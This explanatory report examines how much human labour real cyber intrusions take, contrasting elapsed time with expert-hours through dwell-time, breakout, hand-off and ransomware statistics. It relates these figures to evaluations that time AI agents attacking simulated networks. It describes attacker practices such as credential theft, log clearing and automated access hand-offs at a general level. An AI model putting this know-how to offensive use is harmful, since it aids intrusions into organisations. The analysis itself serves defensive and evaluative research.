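# How Much Human Work Real Cyber Intrusions Take: Durations, Team Sizes and Expert-Hours

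## What does it mean to measure an intrusion in human hours?

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorized entry into an organization's computer network, together with whatever the intruders then do there, such as looking around, taking over more machines, copying files or encrypting them for ransom. Investigators usually describe its length in elapsed time, which is the time between two events such as entry and discovery. Labor is measured in expert-hours, the hours that skilled people actually work on the intrusion, summed over everyone involved. Elapsed time and labor can differ greatly, because an intruder may have access to a network for months but work on it for only a few days. Labor figures for real intrusions are scarce. They are particularly useful to researchers who test AI systems, who rate the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert would need for it.

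The ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), illustrates the gap. The intruders got in on 18 March 2021, when someone opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *HSE Missed Cyber-Attack’s Warning Signs*, they "spent eight weeks accessing sensitive data" before encrypting the files. The consultancy PwC's review for the HSE dates the discovery to the early hours of 14 May, 57 days after entry.

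The dates establish eight weeks of access, not eight weeks of work, as the magazine's wording suggests. A timeline in the Irish state auditor's report, the Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), places one recognizable piece of work, browsing folders and opening files, on 12 and 13 May. We can't tell from these dates how many people worked on the intrusion over the whole period, or for how long. Two people who worked only on those last two days would have put in about 32 hours. Five people working full time for all eight weeks would have put in 1,600. The start date also depends on what is counted. HHS, the US health department, labels 18 March to 14 May the "pre-infection timeline", counting the ransomware as the infection, although the intruders were inside from 18 March.

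### Where people work and where they wait

Mandiant, an incident-response firm owned by Google, divides a typical intrusion into eight phases. Google Cloud's *Targeted attack life cycle* describes what attackers do in each phase and notes that not every attack follows them in order. The phases fit into six simpler stages, with preparation as a separate stage. The source gives no durations, so the right-hand column below is inferred from the nature of the work.

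| Stage | Where people work | Where they wait |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Choosing a target, planning, assembling tools and accounts | For a suitable opening |
| Reconnaissance | Studying the organization's systems and staff from outside, and later its network from inside | While automated searches run |
| Initial access | Gaining a first working foothold and securing it | For an employee to open a message, or for a buyer if the group sells its access |
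| Lateral movement | Obtaining wider privileges, learning what is kept where, moving to further machines | For useful credentials to turn up, or for a quiet hour |
| Reaching the objective | Finding and selecting data, or readying a disruption | While copying or encryption runs |
| Staying or leaving | Adding spare ways in and checking that they still work | For new material worth taking, sometimes for months |

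The stages in the middle of the table repeat. Each time intruders reach a new machine, they look for what else they can reach from it and move on, so reconnaissance and lateral movement alternate many times. Much of the hands-on work probably happens in these stages. The final stage can take the most calendar time but very little labor, since a forgotten way into a network stays open without anyone attending to it.

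Preparation causes the opposite problem, because it can take a lot of work and leave nothing in the victim's records. Network attackers don't publish their hours, but *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) gives the hours for an authorized attack on a different kind of target, an anonymized dataset of web searches. The testers logged 283 hours, of which 98, about a third, went into strategy and planning. One line of attack took 153 hours and produced 93 hits; the other took 32 hours and produced none. Each hit therefore took 1.6 hours if one counts only the line that worked, 2.0 with the failed line included, and 3.0 with planning as well. These figures describe the same attack and differ only in which hours they include. The testers also ran 591 million tokens through Google's Gemini models, so even the largest figure is for people with a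 good deal of machine help. A dataset is not a defended network and the proportions may not carry over, but every estimate of an intrusion's labor requires the same decision about which hours to count.

### Labor, elapsed time and the share between them

In an invented example, Ana and Ben break into a wholesaler's network at nine on a Monday morning. Ana spends six hours that day and four the next working out what is there. She then gets stuck, and neither of them does any work for nine days, until an administrator signs in to a machine they control. On the second Friday they each work seven hours, find the customer database and start copying it. The copy runs unattended over the weekend and finishes at nine on Monday morning.

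The intrusion lasted fourteen days (336 hours), ten of them working days, but took only 24 expert-hours of labor, seventeen from Ana and seven from Ben. An analyst who saw only the dates and assumed two people working eight-hour days would estimate 160 expert-hours, nearly seven times the actual figure. If Ana had also spent twenty hours preparing before the first Monday, the total would be 44 expert-hours, and none of the added hours would fall within the fourteen days.

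What connects the quantities is the active share, the fraction of elapsed time that an average team member spends working on the target:

**expert-hours = people × elapsed hours × active share**

For Ana and Ben that is 2 × 336 × 0.036, or 24 hours. The relation holds by definition, since the active share is labor divided by the hours the team would have worked if everyone had worked around the clock. It is useful because it separates the elapsed time, which investigators can often establish, from the number of people and the active share, which they mostly cannot. Errors in the terms multiply, so an analyst who may be wrong by a factor of two on the number of people and by a factor of five on the active share may be wrong by a factor of ten on the hours, even if the dates are exact.

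Elapsed time can be counted around the clock or in working hours, but the active share has to use the same count. A week has 168 hours around the clock, so a person who spends a full 40-hour week on one target has an active share of 24%. Counted in working hours, the same person's share is 100%. Multiplying an active share from one convention by elapsed hours from the other gives an answer wrong by a factor of about four.

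Some evidence suggests that professional intruders work something like a 40-hour week. In 2013 Mandiant tied a hacking group it called APT1 to a unit of the Chinese army in Shanghai. Mandiant had confirmed 1,905 logins by the group between January 2011 and January 2013 to the relay machines it used to reach its victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China* reports that 97.5% of the logins fell on weekdays, 75% came between 8 a.m. and noon or between 2 and 6 p.m. Chinese time, and another 15% came between 7 and 10 p.m. The Japan Times' *China case suggests hackers punch clock routine day jobs* (2014) reports that only 1.2% came between midnight and 7 a.m. Mandiant saw a similar workday in attacks on the New York Times that it connected with a second group, APT12. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *For Chinese hackers, it's all in a workday*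 (2013) reports that work on those attacks began around 8 a.m. Beijing time and occasionally ran until midnight, and that the attacks sometimes stopped for two weeks at a time for reasons Mandiant could not determine.

This suggests a ceiling of about 24% on the share of elapsed time that an intruder working office hours is active, or a little more with overtime. The share for any one victim must usually be much lower. The Japan Times puts APT1's tally at 141 or more companies since 2006, so its staff were dividing their weeks among targets. Login times are also weak evidence of hours worked, because they mark only when a session opened, and someone can then work for ten minutes or six hours. Ransomware crews, who are paid by results, may not keep government office hours. If we apply the ceiling to the 57 days of the HSE case anyway, it gives about 330 hours for each person involved, but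 the lower bound is unknown.

### Why evaluators of AI systems want the figure

A common yardstick for AI systems is the time horizon: the human task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. They paid skilled people to attempt tasks, took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model:

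**probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))**

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. Evaluators who want more reliability use the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%. For the models in that study, this length was four to six times shorter, so a time horizon needs to be stated with its success rate.

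"Time horizon" measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, not by how long the AI system runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Security writers also use the term in a different sense. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists "time horizon" as one of six attributes of an attacker, along with money and technical sophistication. In that sense, a patient spy agency has a long time horizon even if its staff work only a few hours.

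The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies METR's idea to hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long an expert would need for each task. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also runs larger tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to carry an attack through many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* puts the human time for one 32-step test at 20 hours and states that real attacks take experts "many hours, days, or weeks".

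That range is wide enough to change what the result means. A system that completes a 20-hour task can already do the work of a typical intrusion if one takes 15 expert-hours, but only a twentieth of it if one takes 400. The 20 hours also cover only part of an intrusion, because AISI's cyber ranges are small, undefended networks where the attacker already has initial access. A comparable figure for real intrusions would have to leave out preparation and entry too.

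Evaluators count hours of labor, so elapsed time is a poor basis for their estimates. Kwa and colleagues treat a one-month task as 167 working hours, while a calendar month has about 730 hours. If one intruder worked full time on a target for a month, counting that month of dwell time as 730 hours of work would overstate the labor by a factor of more than four, and by more still if the intruder worked only part time. A large enough team could work more than 730 hours in that month, in which case the same count would understate the labor.

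*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) has a small version of this problem. Some of its human times come from hacking contests and are the times the fastest team took to solve each puzzle. If four people solve a puzzle together in two hours, the recorded time is two hours, though they may have done eight hours of work. If they worked on another puzzle first, the recorded time includes time they didn't spend on this one. Peters acknowledges that teams do both and keeps the times as a useful proxy, but also agrees that using the fastest team's time may help explain why the paper's horizons are so much lower than METR's.

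Even perfect records of labor would leave two further difficulties. First, the hours depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues. METR's task times are those of capable people new to the problem, whereas a ransomware crew on its fiftieth victim is closer to the maintainers, so its hours would understate the task's length by METR's measure. Second, the hours may not form a single task. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work without loss. Some parts of an intrusion, such as trying many possible targets, can be split in the same way, while others depend on what the intruder learned earlier. Total expert-hours are therefore closer to an upper limit on an intrusion's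 length as a task than to the length itself.

### Where the numbers come from

Incident statistics are the largest body of data. The figures in M-Trends 2026, an annual report by Mandiant, are based on the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. Investigators work from traces on the victim's machines, so they can date the first sign of compromise, the spread to other systems and the detection. The best-known statistic is dwell time, the time from the first evidence of compromise to its detection. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* gives a recent median of 14 days, and 122 days in espionage cases. The traces don't show how many people were involved or what else they were working on at the time, and the victim has no logs of the attackers' preparation. The statistics also leave out intrusions that nobody noticed.

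Penetration tests and laboratory experiments come closest to measuring labor directly. Penetration tests are authorized attacks on an agreed set of systems, and companies buy them in person-days. Researchers can also time people carrying out attacks in a laboratory. In both cases, someone knows who worked and for how long, including on failed attempts. These attacks are less realistic, however, because the attackers have permission, a defined scope and a deadline, and don't fear arrest.

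The third source is documented campaigns, which are operations that investigators, prosecutors or leaks have exposed in detail. Only this source can show real attackers' staffing, working hours and idle weeks, as the APT1 logins did. However, few campaigns have been documented, they over-represent groups that were prominent or careless enough to be caught, and the evidence of hours worked is nearly always indirect.

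Where none of these supplies a number, modelers ask people to estimate it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) fills in nine models of AI-assisted attacks with estimates from a panel of human experts and, as an experiment, from language models simulating experts. Such estimates can cover every stage, including those that leave no trace, but they are judgments and still need checking against hours that people actually worked.

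## How much does dwell time say about the attacker's work?

Incident-response firms publish dwell time every year, and people usually quote it when they want to know how long an intrusion takes. But it depends heavily on the victim, because investigators date the start from whatever traces have survived, and the end is when somebody notices the intrusion.

### How investigators fix the two dates

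Investigators start from the date the intrusion was discovered, when an employee noticed a strange login, the police called, or a ransom note appeared. They then work backward through login records, network logs and files on the affected machines to the oldest trace of the intruder. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) counts the days between the two dates and reports the median.

The oldest trace can date from long after the attacker started work. When an intruder uses a stolen password, the first sign is typically a login that looks normal. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the annual report of the British security firm Sophos, notes that the password may have been stolen long before that login. In 42% of its cases, investigators could establish that the attacker had valid credentials but not how the attacker got them.

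The end date can come from the victim, an outsider such as the police or a security company, or the attacker. The table gives Mandiant's figures for each. The 2024 medians come from *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025), a summary by the head of the firm's consulting arm.

| Who first noticed or announced the intrusion | Share of cases, 2024 | Median dwell time, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time, 2025 |
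|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 43% | 10 days | 52% | 9 days |
| An outside party | 43% | 26 days | 34% | 26 days |
| The attacker, usually in a ransom note | 14% | 5 days | 14% | 7 days |
| All cases | 100% | 11 days | 100% | 14 days |

Two groups of intruders could do identical work and have dwell times of 9 and 26 days, because the first victim's staff read the alerts and the second victim learned of the intrusion only when someone outside called.

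These figures depend on how the cases are grouped, so anyone quoting them should check the grouping. Mandiant also prints a simpler series with only two categories, internal and external detection. Its external median rises from 11 days in 2024 to 25 in 2025, probably because Mandiant changed how it grouped its cases. When outside parties alerted the victim, the median was 26 days in both years. The 11-day figure for 2024 evidently combines those cases with ones where the victim learned of the intrusion from a ransom note. The 25-day figure for 2025 hardly can, since ransom notes made up more than a quarter of external detections and should have pulled a combined median well below 25 days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* nevertheless reports the rise as a substantial lengthening.

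The calculation itself is short:

**dwell time = earliest of (V, O, A) − E**

V is the date the victim notices the intrusion, O is the date an outsider notices it, A is the date the attacker announces it, and E is the date of the oldest surviving trace. The attacker chooses A and can make E later by deleting evidence, but none of the four dates measures how much work the attacker did.

### Short cases and long ones

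Dwell times vary widely around the median of 14 days. In 2025, 41.5% of Mandiant's cases were detected within a week, while 38% went undetected for more than a month and nearly 12% for more than six months.

Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false identities and send their pay to the regime. Part of the rise may reflect a change in which attackers the firm investigated. In the executive edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), espionage groups make up 16% of the attackers observed, up from 8% the year before.

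The IT workers had the same median dwell time as the espionage cases, 122 days. But an employee with a false identity doesn't have to break in, so their dwell time is roughly how long they work there before anyone finds out. Someone employed full time for 122 days works about 700 hours, nearly all of it on ordinary IT tasks for the employer. It would make no sense to count those hours as intrusion work, but the global median includes these cases along with the break-ins.

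The longest dwell-time figure in this year's report is for intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, malware that gives intruders a hidden way back in. Intruders install it on network appliances, which can't run ordinary security software. Mandiant puts the average dwell time at 393 days. Because this is an average and not a median, a few extremely long cases could account for much of it. An intruder can leave such a foothold alone for months, for reasons covered in a later section.

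Ransomware is at the other end. The seven-day median in the table is for cases in which the attackers announced themselves, which isn't quite a median for ransomware. Mandiant found that attackers gave the first notice in only 44% of ransomware cases, while victims noticed first in 41% and outsiders in 15%. Sophos' figures allow another rough check. The median was five days across all the cases where clients called in its incident responders, and six days across those without ransomware. The median of a combined group always lies between the medians of its parts, so the ransomware cases must have a median of five days or less.

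In a ransomware attack, dwell time ends when the ransom note appears. The attackers choose that moment partly for their own convenience, which can add waiting time. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware deployments came outside the victim's business hours, which suggests that some crews finish preparing and then wait until the office is empty. But if business hours run from eight to six on weekdays, about 70% of the week falls outside them. Attackers who ignored the clock would therefore still have hit about 70%, so the preference is weaker than it would seem from the 88% figure alone.

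### Why Sophos' median is three days and Mandiant's is 14

Sophos' overall median dwell time was three days, from 661 cases between November 2024 and October 2025. Mandiant's median was about five times as long, but the two firms have different clients and find out about intrusions in different ways, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the attackers in Sophos' cases worked faster.

Of the Sophos cases, 69% came from its managed-detection service, in which the company's staff watch a client's network continuously. The median dwell time in those cases was two days. The other 31% came from incident response, where a client calls for help after something has gone wrong, and the median was five days. The two-day figure largely measures how quickly Sophos notices an intrusion. The size of the victims also matters, since 84% of the cases came from organizations with fewer than 1,000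 employees, which have less to explore and are perhaps less likely to interest a spy agency.

A change in the mix of cases can by itself change the median dwell time. SecurityBrief UK reports that in an earlier edition the median fell from four days to two because Sophos had added its managed-detection cases to the data. Someone who saw only the two medians might have concluded that attackers were working twice as fast.

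Sophos believes that both attackers and defenders have sped up. Its best evidence comes from cases of data theft, where attackers copied data out about 79 hours after the start of the attack and less than two hours before detection. If that is typical, dwell time in these cases is close to the time the attackers needed to reach what they came for. It is therefore a much better guide to the attacker's activity than in an espionage case, where the intruder may reach the data in the first week and stay for a year. The 79 hours still include the attackers' sleep and any time they spent on other victims.

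### A falling median with the same amount of work

Mandiant's series goes back to 2011, and over that period the median fell by a factor of about 30.

| Year | Median, all cases | Median when the victim noticed | Share of cases the victim noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | not given | 6% |
| 2015 | 146 days | 56 days | 47% |
| 2018 | 78 days | 50.5 days | 59% |
| 2020 | 24 days | 12 days | 59% |
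| 2022 | 16 days | 13 days | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 9 days | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 10 days | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 9 days | 52% |

Better detection must explain much of this. In 2011 victims discovered only 6% of the intrusions themselves, and in later years those who did so took less and less time. A change in the mix of cases explains another part. According to Help Net Security's *Global attacker median dwell time continues to fall* (2024), a larger proportion of ransomware incidents likely drove the drop from 16 days to 10 in 2023. Ransomware crews reveal themselves, so each extra ransomware case adds a short dwell time to the data even if detection hasn't improved.

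Dwell time can fall sharply with much less change in the attacker's labor. Suppose an attacker works 20 hours a week on a victim for three weeks, then leaves a way back in and turns to other things. She has done 60 hours of work whether the victim finds her after 416 days, the 2011 median, or after 146, 78 or 24 days. Detection reduces her work only if it comes before the end of the third week. If she is found after 14 days, she has done 40 hours, and after 10 days, about 29. If her dwell time followed the median, it would fall by 97% between 2011 and 2025, while her labor would fall by a third, all of it after 2021, when the median was 21 days.

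She might also respond to better detection by doing the same 60 hours of work in just ten days. The median would then fall, but her labor would not change. Or she might use better tools and need only 30 hours. We can't tell from the published series which of these happened.

*M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024) reports that Mandiant's red teams, which imitate real intruders with the client's permission, need five to seven days on average to achieve their objectives. If real attackers in 2011 needed about that long, then for most of a 416-day dwell time they had either finished or were returning to do more. By 2023, the median dwell time was 10 days, which is comparable to the time the red teams needed. Dwell time is therefore a tighter upper bound on the attacker's work than it used to be, mainly because defenders have cut much of the idle time at the end.

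### Intrusions that nobody finds and logs that nobody kept

All these medians leave out intrusions that nobody noticed, or that nobody paid a firm to investigate. An intrusion that began in 2025 may not be discovered until 2027, and will then count as a two-year case in the 2027 figures. This delay pulls the median down, especially when intrusions are becoming more frequent, because quick discoveries enter the data at once and slow ones enter years later. Automatic defenses also stop some intruders within minutes, and few organizations hire an investigator for those cases, so their absence pushes the median up.

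It is hard to say how counting undiscovered intrusions would change an estimate of labor. The intruders could be patient teams who left few traces because they put in thousands of careful hours, or people who left few because they logged in with a stolen password, took one folder and were gone the same afternoon.

Missing logs can make an intrusion appear to have started later than it did. Many organizations keep logs for 90 days. If an intruder entered 393 days ago and the logs are the only evidence, the oldest trace an investigator can find is 90 days old, and the measured dwell time is less than a quarter of the true one. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that such policies leave victims of BRICKSTORM "completely blind" to how the intruders first got in. The appliances where the malware sits have little storage, so they often hold little other evidence. Some intruders also clear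 logs and falsify file dates. Investigators must have found older evidence in at least some of these cases to arrive at an average of 393 days, and in the others the true entry may have been earlier than the measured one.

A 90-day limit on logs would distort the figures for most long-term intrusions more than Mandiant's global median. Suppose every case longer than 90 days were recorded as exactly 90. The global median would still be 14 days, because those cases would still be in the upper half, but the espionage median would drop from 122 days to 90. Shorter retention would distort the global median too. If only a seven-day log survives, a two-week intrusion appears to have lasted one week. Sophos reports that problems with log retention doubled in a year, largely because of firewalls that keep only seven days of logs by default, and in some cases 24 hours.

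Sophos also excluded incidents that its staff could not clarify sufficiently. These presumably include the cases with the worst logs, which may differ from the cases it kept.

### What dwell time can limit

If the team size is known, dwell time does limit how much labor could have taken place inside the network. At 40 hours a week, 14 days allow at most 80 hours per person, and 122 days about 700. A team of three with a 14-day dwell time could have worked up to 240 expert-hours inside the network before detection. A weekly allowance does not work for very short cases, because someone in a hurry can work 12 hours a day for three days. That is 36 hours, about double what a 40-hour week would allow over the same period.

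Dwell time gives only a loose upper limit on the attacker's work, and no lower limit. The invented Ana and Ben, for example, worked 24 of a possible 160 hours. An upper limit based on the median dwell time applies only to an intrusion of that length, and half of all intrusions last at least as long.

Dwell time can also understate the attacker's work. If the logs don't go back to the real entry, the count misses work done before they begin. Attackers can also keep working after they are detected, until the victim gets them out. In one phishing case that Sophos handled, the victim was slow to reset stolen passwords, and the attacker kept a session open for nearly a week and used another employee's account to send a third wave of messages.

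Dwell time excludes preparation, and some of the uncounted work may have been done by a different group from the one under investigation. In 30% of the ransomware cases where Mandiant could identify the way in, another group had already broken in and passed on its access. Dwell time includes that first group's hours only if investigators count from its break-in.

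## What do breakout and hand-off times measure?

Breakout time runs from initial access to lateral movement onto another system. Hand-off time runs from one group's initial access to the transfer of that access to another group. Both cover a small part of an intrusion, and attackers often shorten them by doing work beforehand. These popular statistics can therefore give the impression that an intruder needs only minutes or seconds, whereas dwell time usually overstates how long attackers work.

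### 29 minutes to a second machine

CrowdStrike, a US security company whose software monitors its clients' machines, introduced breakout time as a deadline for defenders. According to its *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021), an intruder still on one machine causes only minor cleanup work but can cause a serious breach after spreading to others. CrowdStrike therefore advises companies to detect an intrusion within one minute, assess it within ten and contain it within sixty. For setting such a deadline, it doesn't matter how many people the attackers have or how long they prepared.

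CrowdStrike's Global Threat Report (2026) gives an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, less than half the time the company's own advice allows. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

CrowdStrike describes the change from 2024 as "a 65% increase in speed", which is easy to misread as 65% less time. CrowdStrike (2025) gave an average of 48 minutes for 2024, so the arithmetic is:

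**speed: 48 ÷ 29 = 1.655, or about 65% faster**

**time: (48 − 29) ÷ 48 = 0.396, or about 40% less**

Taking 65% off 48 minutes would give 17 minutes. A 40% reduction is still larger than the previous two. CrowdStrike (2024) reported that average breakout time fell 26%, from 84 minutes in 2022 to 62 in 2023, and it then fell another 23% to 48 minutes.

### Which intrusions CrowdStrike counts

CrowdStrike can time a breakout only if the attackers reach a second machine and the company can date both the initial compromise and that move. The 2018 averages in CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) cover only intrusions in which the company detected lateral movement and knew what kind of attacker was responsible. The 2020 average for criminals, in CrowdStrike's *The Myth of Part-Time Threat Hunting, Part 1*, covers only hands-on intrusions, in which a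 person operates the compromised machine.

If the 2025 average follows similar rules, it leaves out every intruder who never got past the first machine, including slow ones whom defenders removed in time. Suppose five attackers would need 15, 30, 45, 90 and 120 minutes to break out, an average of 60. If defenders start removing anyone still on the first machine after an hour, the two slowest never break out, and the published average falls to 30 minutes even though no attacker worked faster.

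As with dwell time, missing records can make the measurement start late. CrowdStrike's staff routinely see lateral movement start from machines that don't run the company's software.

The mix of attackers matters too, as the older averages show.

| Year | Average, all attackers | Average, criminals only |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | just under 2 hours | not given |
| 2018 | about 4.5 hours | 9 hours 42 minutes |
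| 2019 | about 9 hours | not given |
| 2020 | 4 hours 37 minutes | between 1 and 2 hours |
| 2021, to August | about 2.5 hours | about 1.5 hours |
| 2024 | not given | 48 minutes |
| 2025 | not given | 29 minutes |

CrowdStrike attributes the rise up to 2019 largely to a growing number of criminals who were less skilled than state hackers. In 2018 criminals were the slowest group CrowdStrike measured, while Russian state hackers averaged under 19 minutes. By 2021 criminals were faster than the overall average.

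Averages for different groups of attackers are easy to confuse. OODA Loop's *Attacker Breakout Time Now Less Than 30 Minutes* (2021) reports that breakout time fell by 67% in a year, to 1 hour 32 minutes. Comparing the 2020 average for all attackers with what appears to be a 2021 average for criminals alone gives that 67% drop. The average for all attackers fell by about 46%. The average for criminals could have fallen by a quarter at most, because it was already under two hours in 2020.

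The headline has a different problem. Attackers broke out within 30 minutes in just over a third of those intrusions, while the mean was 92 minutes. For both to be true, the remaining intrusions must have taken more than two hours on average:

**(92 − ⅓ × 30) ÷ ⅔ = 123 minutes**

So the 92-minute average combined a fast group with a much slower one. The 29-minute average for 2025 may do the same, but CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't give the median or the number of cases. An average of 29 minutes could come from nine breakouts of 5 minutes and one of about four hours, or from ten that each took close to half an hour.

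CrowdStrike links the faster breakouts to attackers' use of AI, but Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Better access at the start could also explain much of the speed. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026) reports that attackers use social engineering (deceiving people) to reach highly privileged systems sooner. CrowdStrike (2026) found no malware in 82% of its detections, because attackers used valid passwords and other trusted routes. Someone who starts with an administrator's password may be able to sign in to a second machine almost at once. Breakout time starts at initial access, so it doesn't include the time spent getting that password.

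Future averages may be even harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike now counts automated attacks along with hands-on ones in its separate Threat Hunting Report. If the company also included automated attacks in its breakout times, the average would probably fall even if human attackers worked no faster.

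### A hand-off in 22 seconds

Some criminal groups break into networks and then hand access to other groups, who carry out the rest of the attack. Mandiant measures the time between the break-in and this hand-off. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant saw such hand-offs in only 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security.

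The interval fell from eight hours to 22 seconds as the first group changed how it hands over access. In Mandiant's account, it increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware, or a hidden connection for that group, during the initial infection, instead of offering the access for sale on an underground market. Mandiant adds that the short interval can often result from an automated process. The eight hours were therefore probably spent mostly waiting for a buyer, and the 22 seconds mostly waiting for a program to run, so neither figure is much use as a measure of labor.

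The second group also doesn't have to start work as soon as it has access. Mandiant notes that such groups can use the prepared foothold "on their own timeline". In a 2025 case described by Help Net Security, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity, after which the group destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. That wait was about 190 times the median hand-off time, and it doesn't include the second group's own work.

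The mix of cases affects this median too. Suppose automatic transfers take 20 seconds and sales take ten hours. Increasing the share of automatic transfers from 45% to 55% would then cut the median from ten hours to 20 seconds. Mandiant's median fell steadily from 2023, so the real cases must be more varied than this, but a modest change in how groups cooperate could still account for much of the drop.

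### Preparing once for many victims

Prepared tools can cut the measured time without cutting the labor. Suppose an attacker needs 40 minutes to get from the first machine to the second by hand. She then spends 30 hours writing a program that does it unattended in one minute. Her breakout time falls from 40 minutes to one, regardless of how often she uses the program. But her labor for this step depends on the number of victims:

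**labor per victim = preparation ÷ number of victims + hands-on time**

The program reduces her hands-on time to zero. If she attacks ten victims, her work on the program comes to three hours per victim, more than four times what the step took by hand. If she attacks a thousand, it comes to less than two minutes per victim. The program saves her labor only if she attacks more than 45 victims.

The 30 hours should be spread over all of a criminal group's victims when estimating how much work each attack takes, but counted in full when estimating how long a person would need to carry out this step automatically, starting from scratch. The measured breakout time is one minute in both cases.

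### From entry to ransomware

Time-to-ransom covers much more of an intrusion, from initial access to ransomware deployment. Huntress (2026), a security company that monitors its customers' systems, reports an average of 20 hours for 2025, up from 17 in 2024. CrowdStrike's 29 minutes would be about 2% of that, although the two companies have different customers.

Huntress draws on data from more than four million machines, and ransomware accounted for 5% of its incidents in 2025, but it doesn't state how many cases went into the 20-hour average. Huntress' *For Ransomware, Time (to Ransom) is Money* explains the method used for the previous year's figure. Analysts worked back through the logs, as investigators do for dwell time, to initial access or, if they couldn't find it, to the first visible malicious activity. Some victims installed Huntress' software only after they suspected an attack,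 or left it off some machines, so the count may start too late. Huntress' customers also tend to have smaller networks, which may be quicker to take over. Its average may therefore be low for ransomware in general. In Sophos' ransomware cases, the median dwell time was up to five days.

Individual cases vary widely. In the earlier data, some groups averaged just over four hours. In an attack on a healthcare organization, a machine the attacker controlled had access to an account for a little over nine minutes on 22 December. Six days later, someone used an administrator account to steal passwords and encrypt machines in quick succession. The records, which may be incomplete, show little sign of work between those dates.

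Huntress also counted the actions attackers took in the 48 hours before triggering the ransomware, such as running commands to gain wider privileges. The average was 18, though some groups took fewer than ten and others more than 30. Eighteen actions over 17 hours is about one an hour. An action might take seconds or much longer, so the count doesn't convert into hours of labor, but it hardly suggests that someone was typing the whole time.

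Huntress gives two explanations for the rise from 17 to 20 hours. It believes attackers now spend longer finding and copying data, often in the last six hours, which could mean more work. It also sees longer pauses, probably because groups have heavier workloads and take longer to pass access on, and these would add waiting time rather than work.

Mandiant and Huntress look at different events, so slower hand-offs don't necessarily contradict Mandiant's 22 seconds. Mandiant stops counting when the second group has access, while Huntress sees the delay before anyone uses that access. This delay can grow even as the transfer gets faster.

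Huntress' 20 hours matches the human time that AISI gives for its 32-step test, but this is a coincidence because AISI's figure is an estimate of labor and Huntress' is elapsed time.

### How much labor fits into 29 minutes

Like dwell time, these intervals limit only the labor done within them, to 29 minutes per person for an average breakout and 20 hours per person for Huntress' average. The labor that made the breakout possible can be much greater because it includes earlier work, such as stealing a password or writing a program. If one person was at the keyboard throughout, the first move to a second machine required at least 29 minutes of labor in total. That minimum doesn't hold if a script made the move, because perhaps nobody was working during the interval. Breakout time also doesn't show how long the attackers then need to explore the rest of the network and find what they came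 for.

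## How long did attackers take in controlled experiments?

Researchers who time attackers in controlled experiments often report time to compromise, the time an attacker needs to gain a given level of control over a system. In the best-known experiment, a successful attack took a few hours' work on average. Models that researchers later built on that experiment often give days or weeks, mainly because the models add calendar time to hours of work.

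### A pilot with 13 students

In February 1993, researchers from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and City University in London invited students to attack a computer system at Chalmers. The system had 22 workstations and a shared file server, and other people kept using it throughout. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, describe it as the first such experiment they knew of. They wanted to measure security the way engineers measure reliability, for example by the average time a part runs before it fails. They set out to measure the attacker's effort rather than elapsed time, because the hours when nobody is attacking a system show nothing about how well it resists attack. They defined effort to include working time, skill, experience, money and other resources.

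The attackers were final-year students who worked with computers in their spare time. They already had ordinary accounts and could sit down at the workstations, so the experiment skipped initial access. Twenty-two people came to the briefing, and 13 of them submitted at least one report. Over seven weeks they submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach (successful attack) reports, almost half of them in the first few days.

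The researchers had hoped for three to five days of work from each student. They set no deadline at first, because people who know when an experiment ends may leave their work until the last days. After about a month there was so little activity that they announced a deadline. Some students had stopped once they controlled the server, apparently disappointed that it was so easy. The seven weeks therefore reflect the students' interest more than the difficulty of the attacks.

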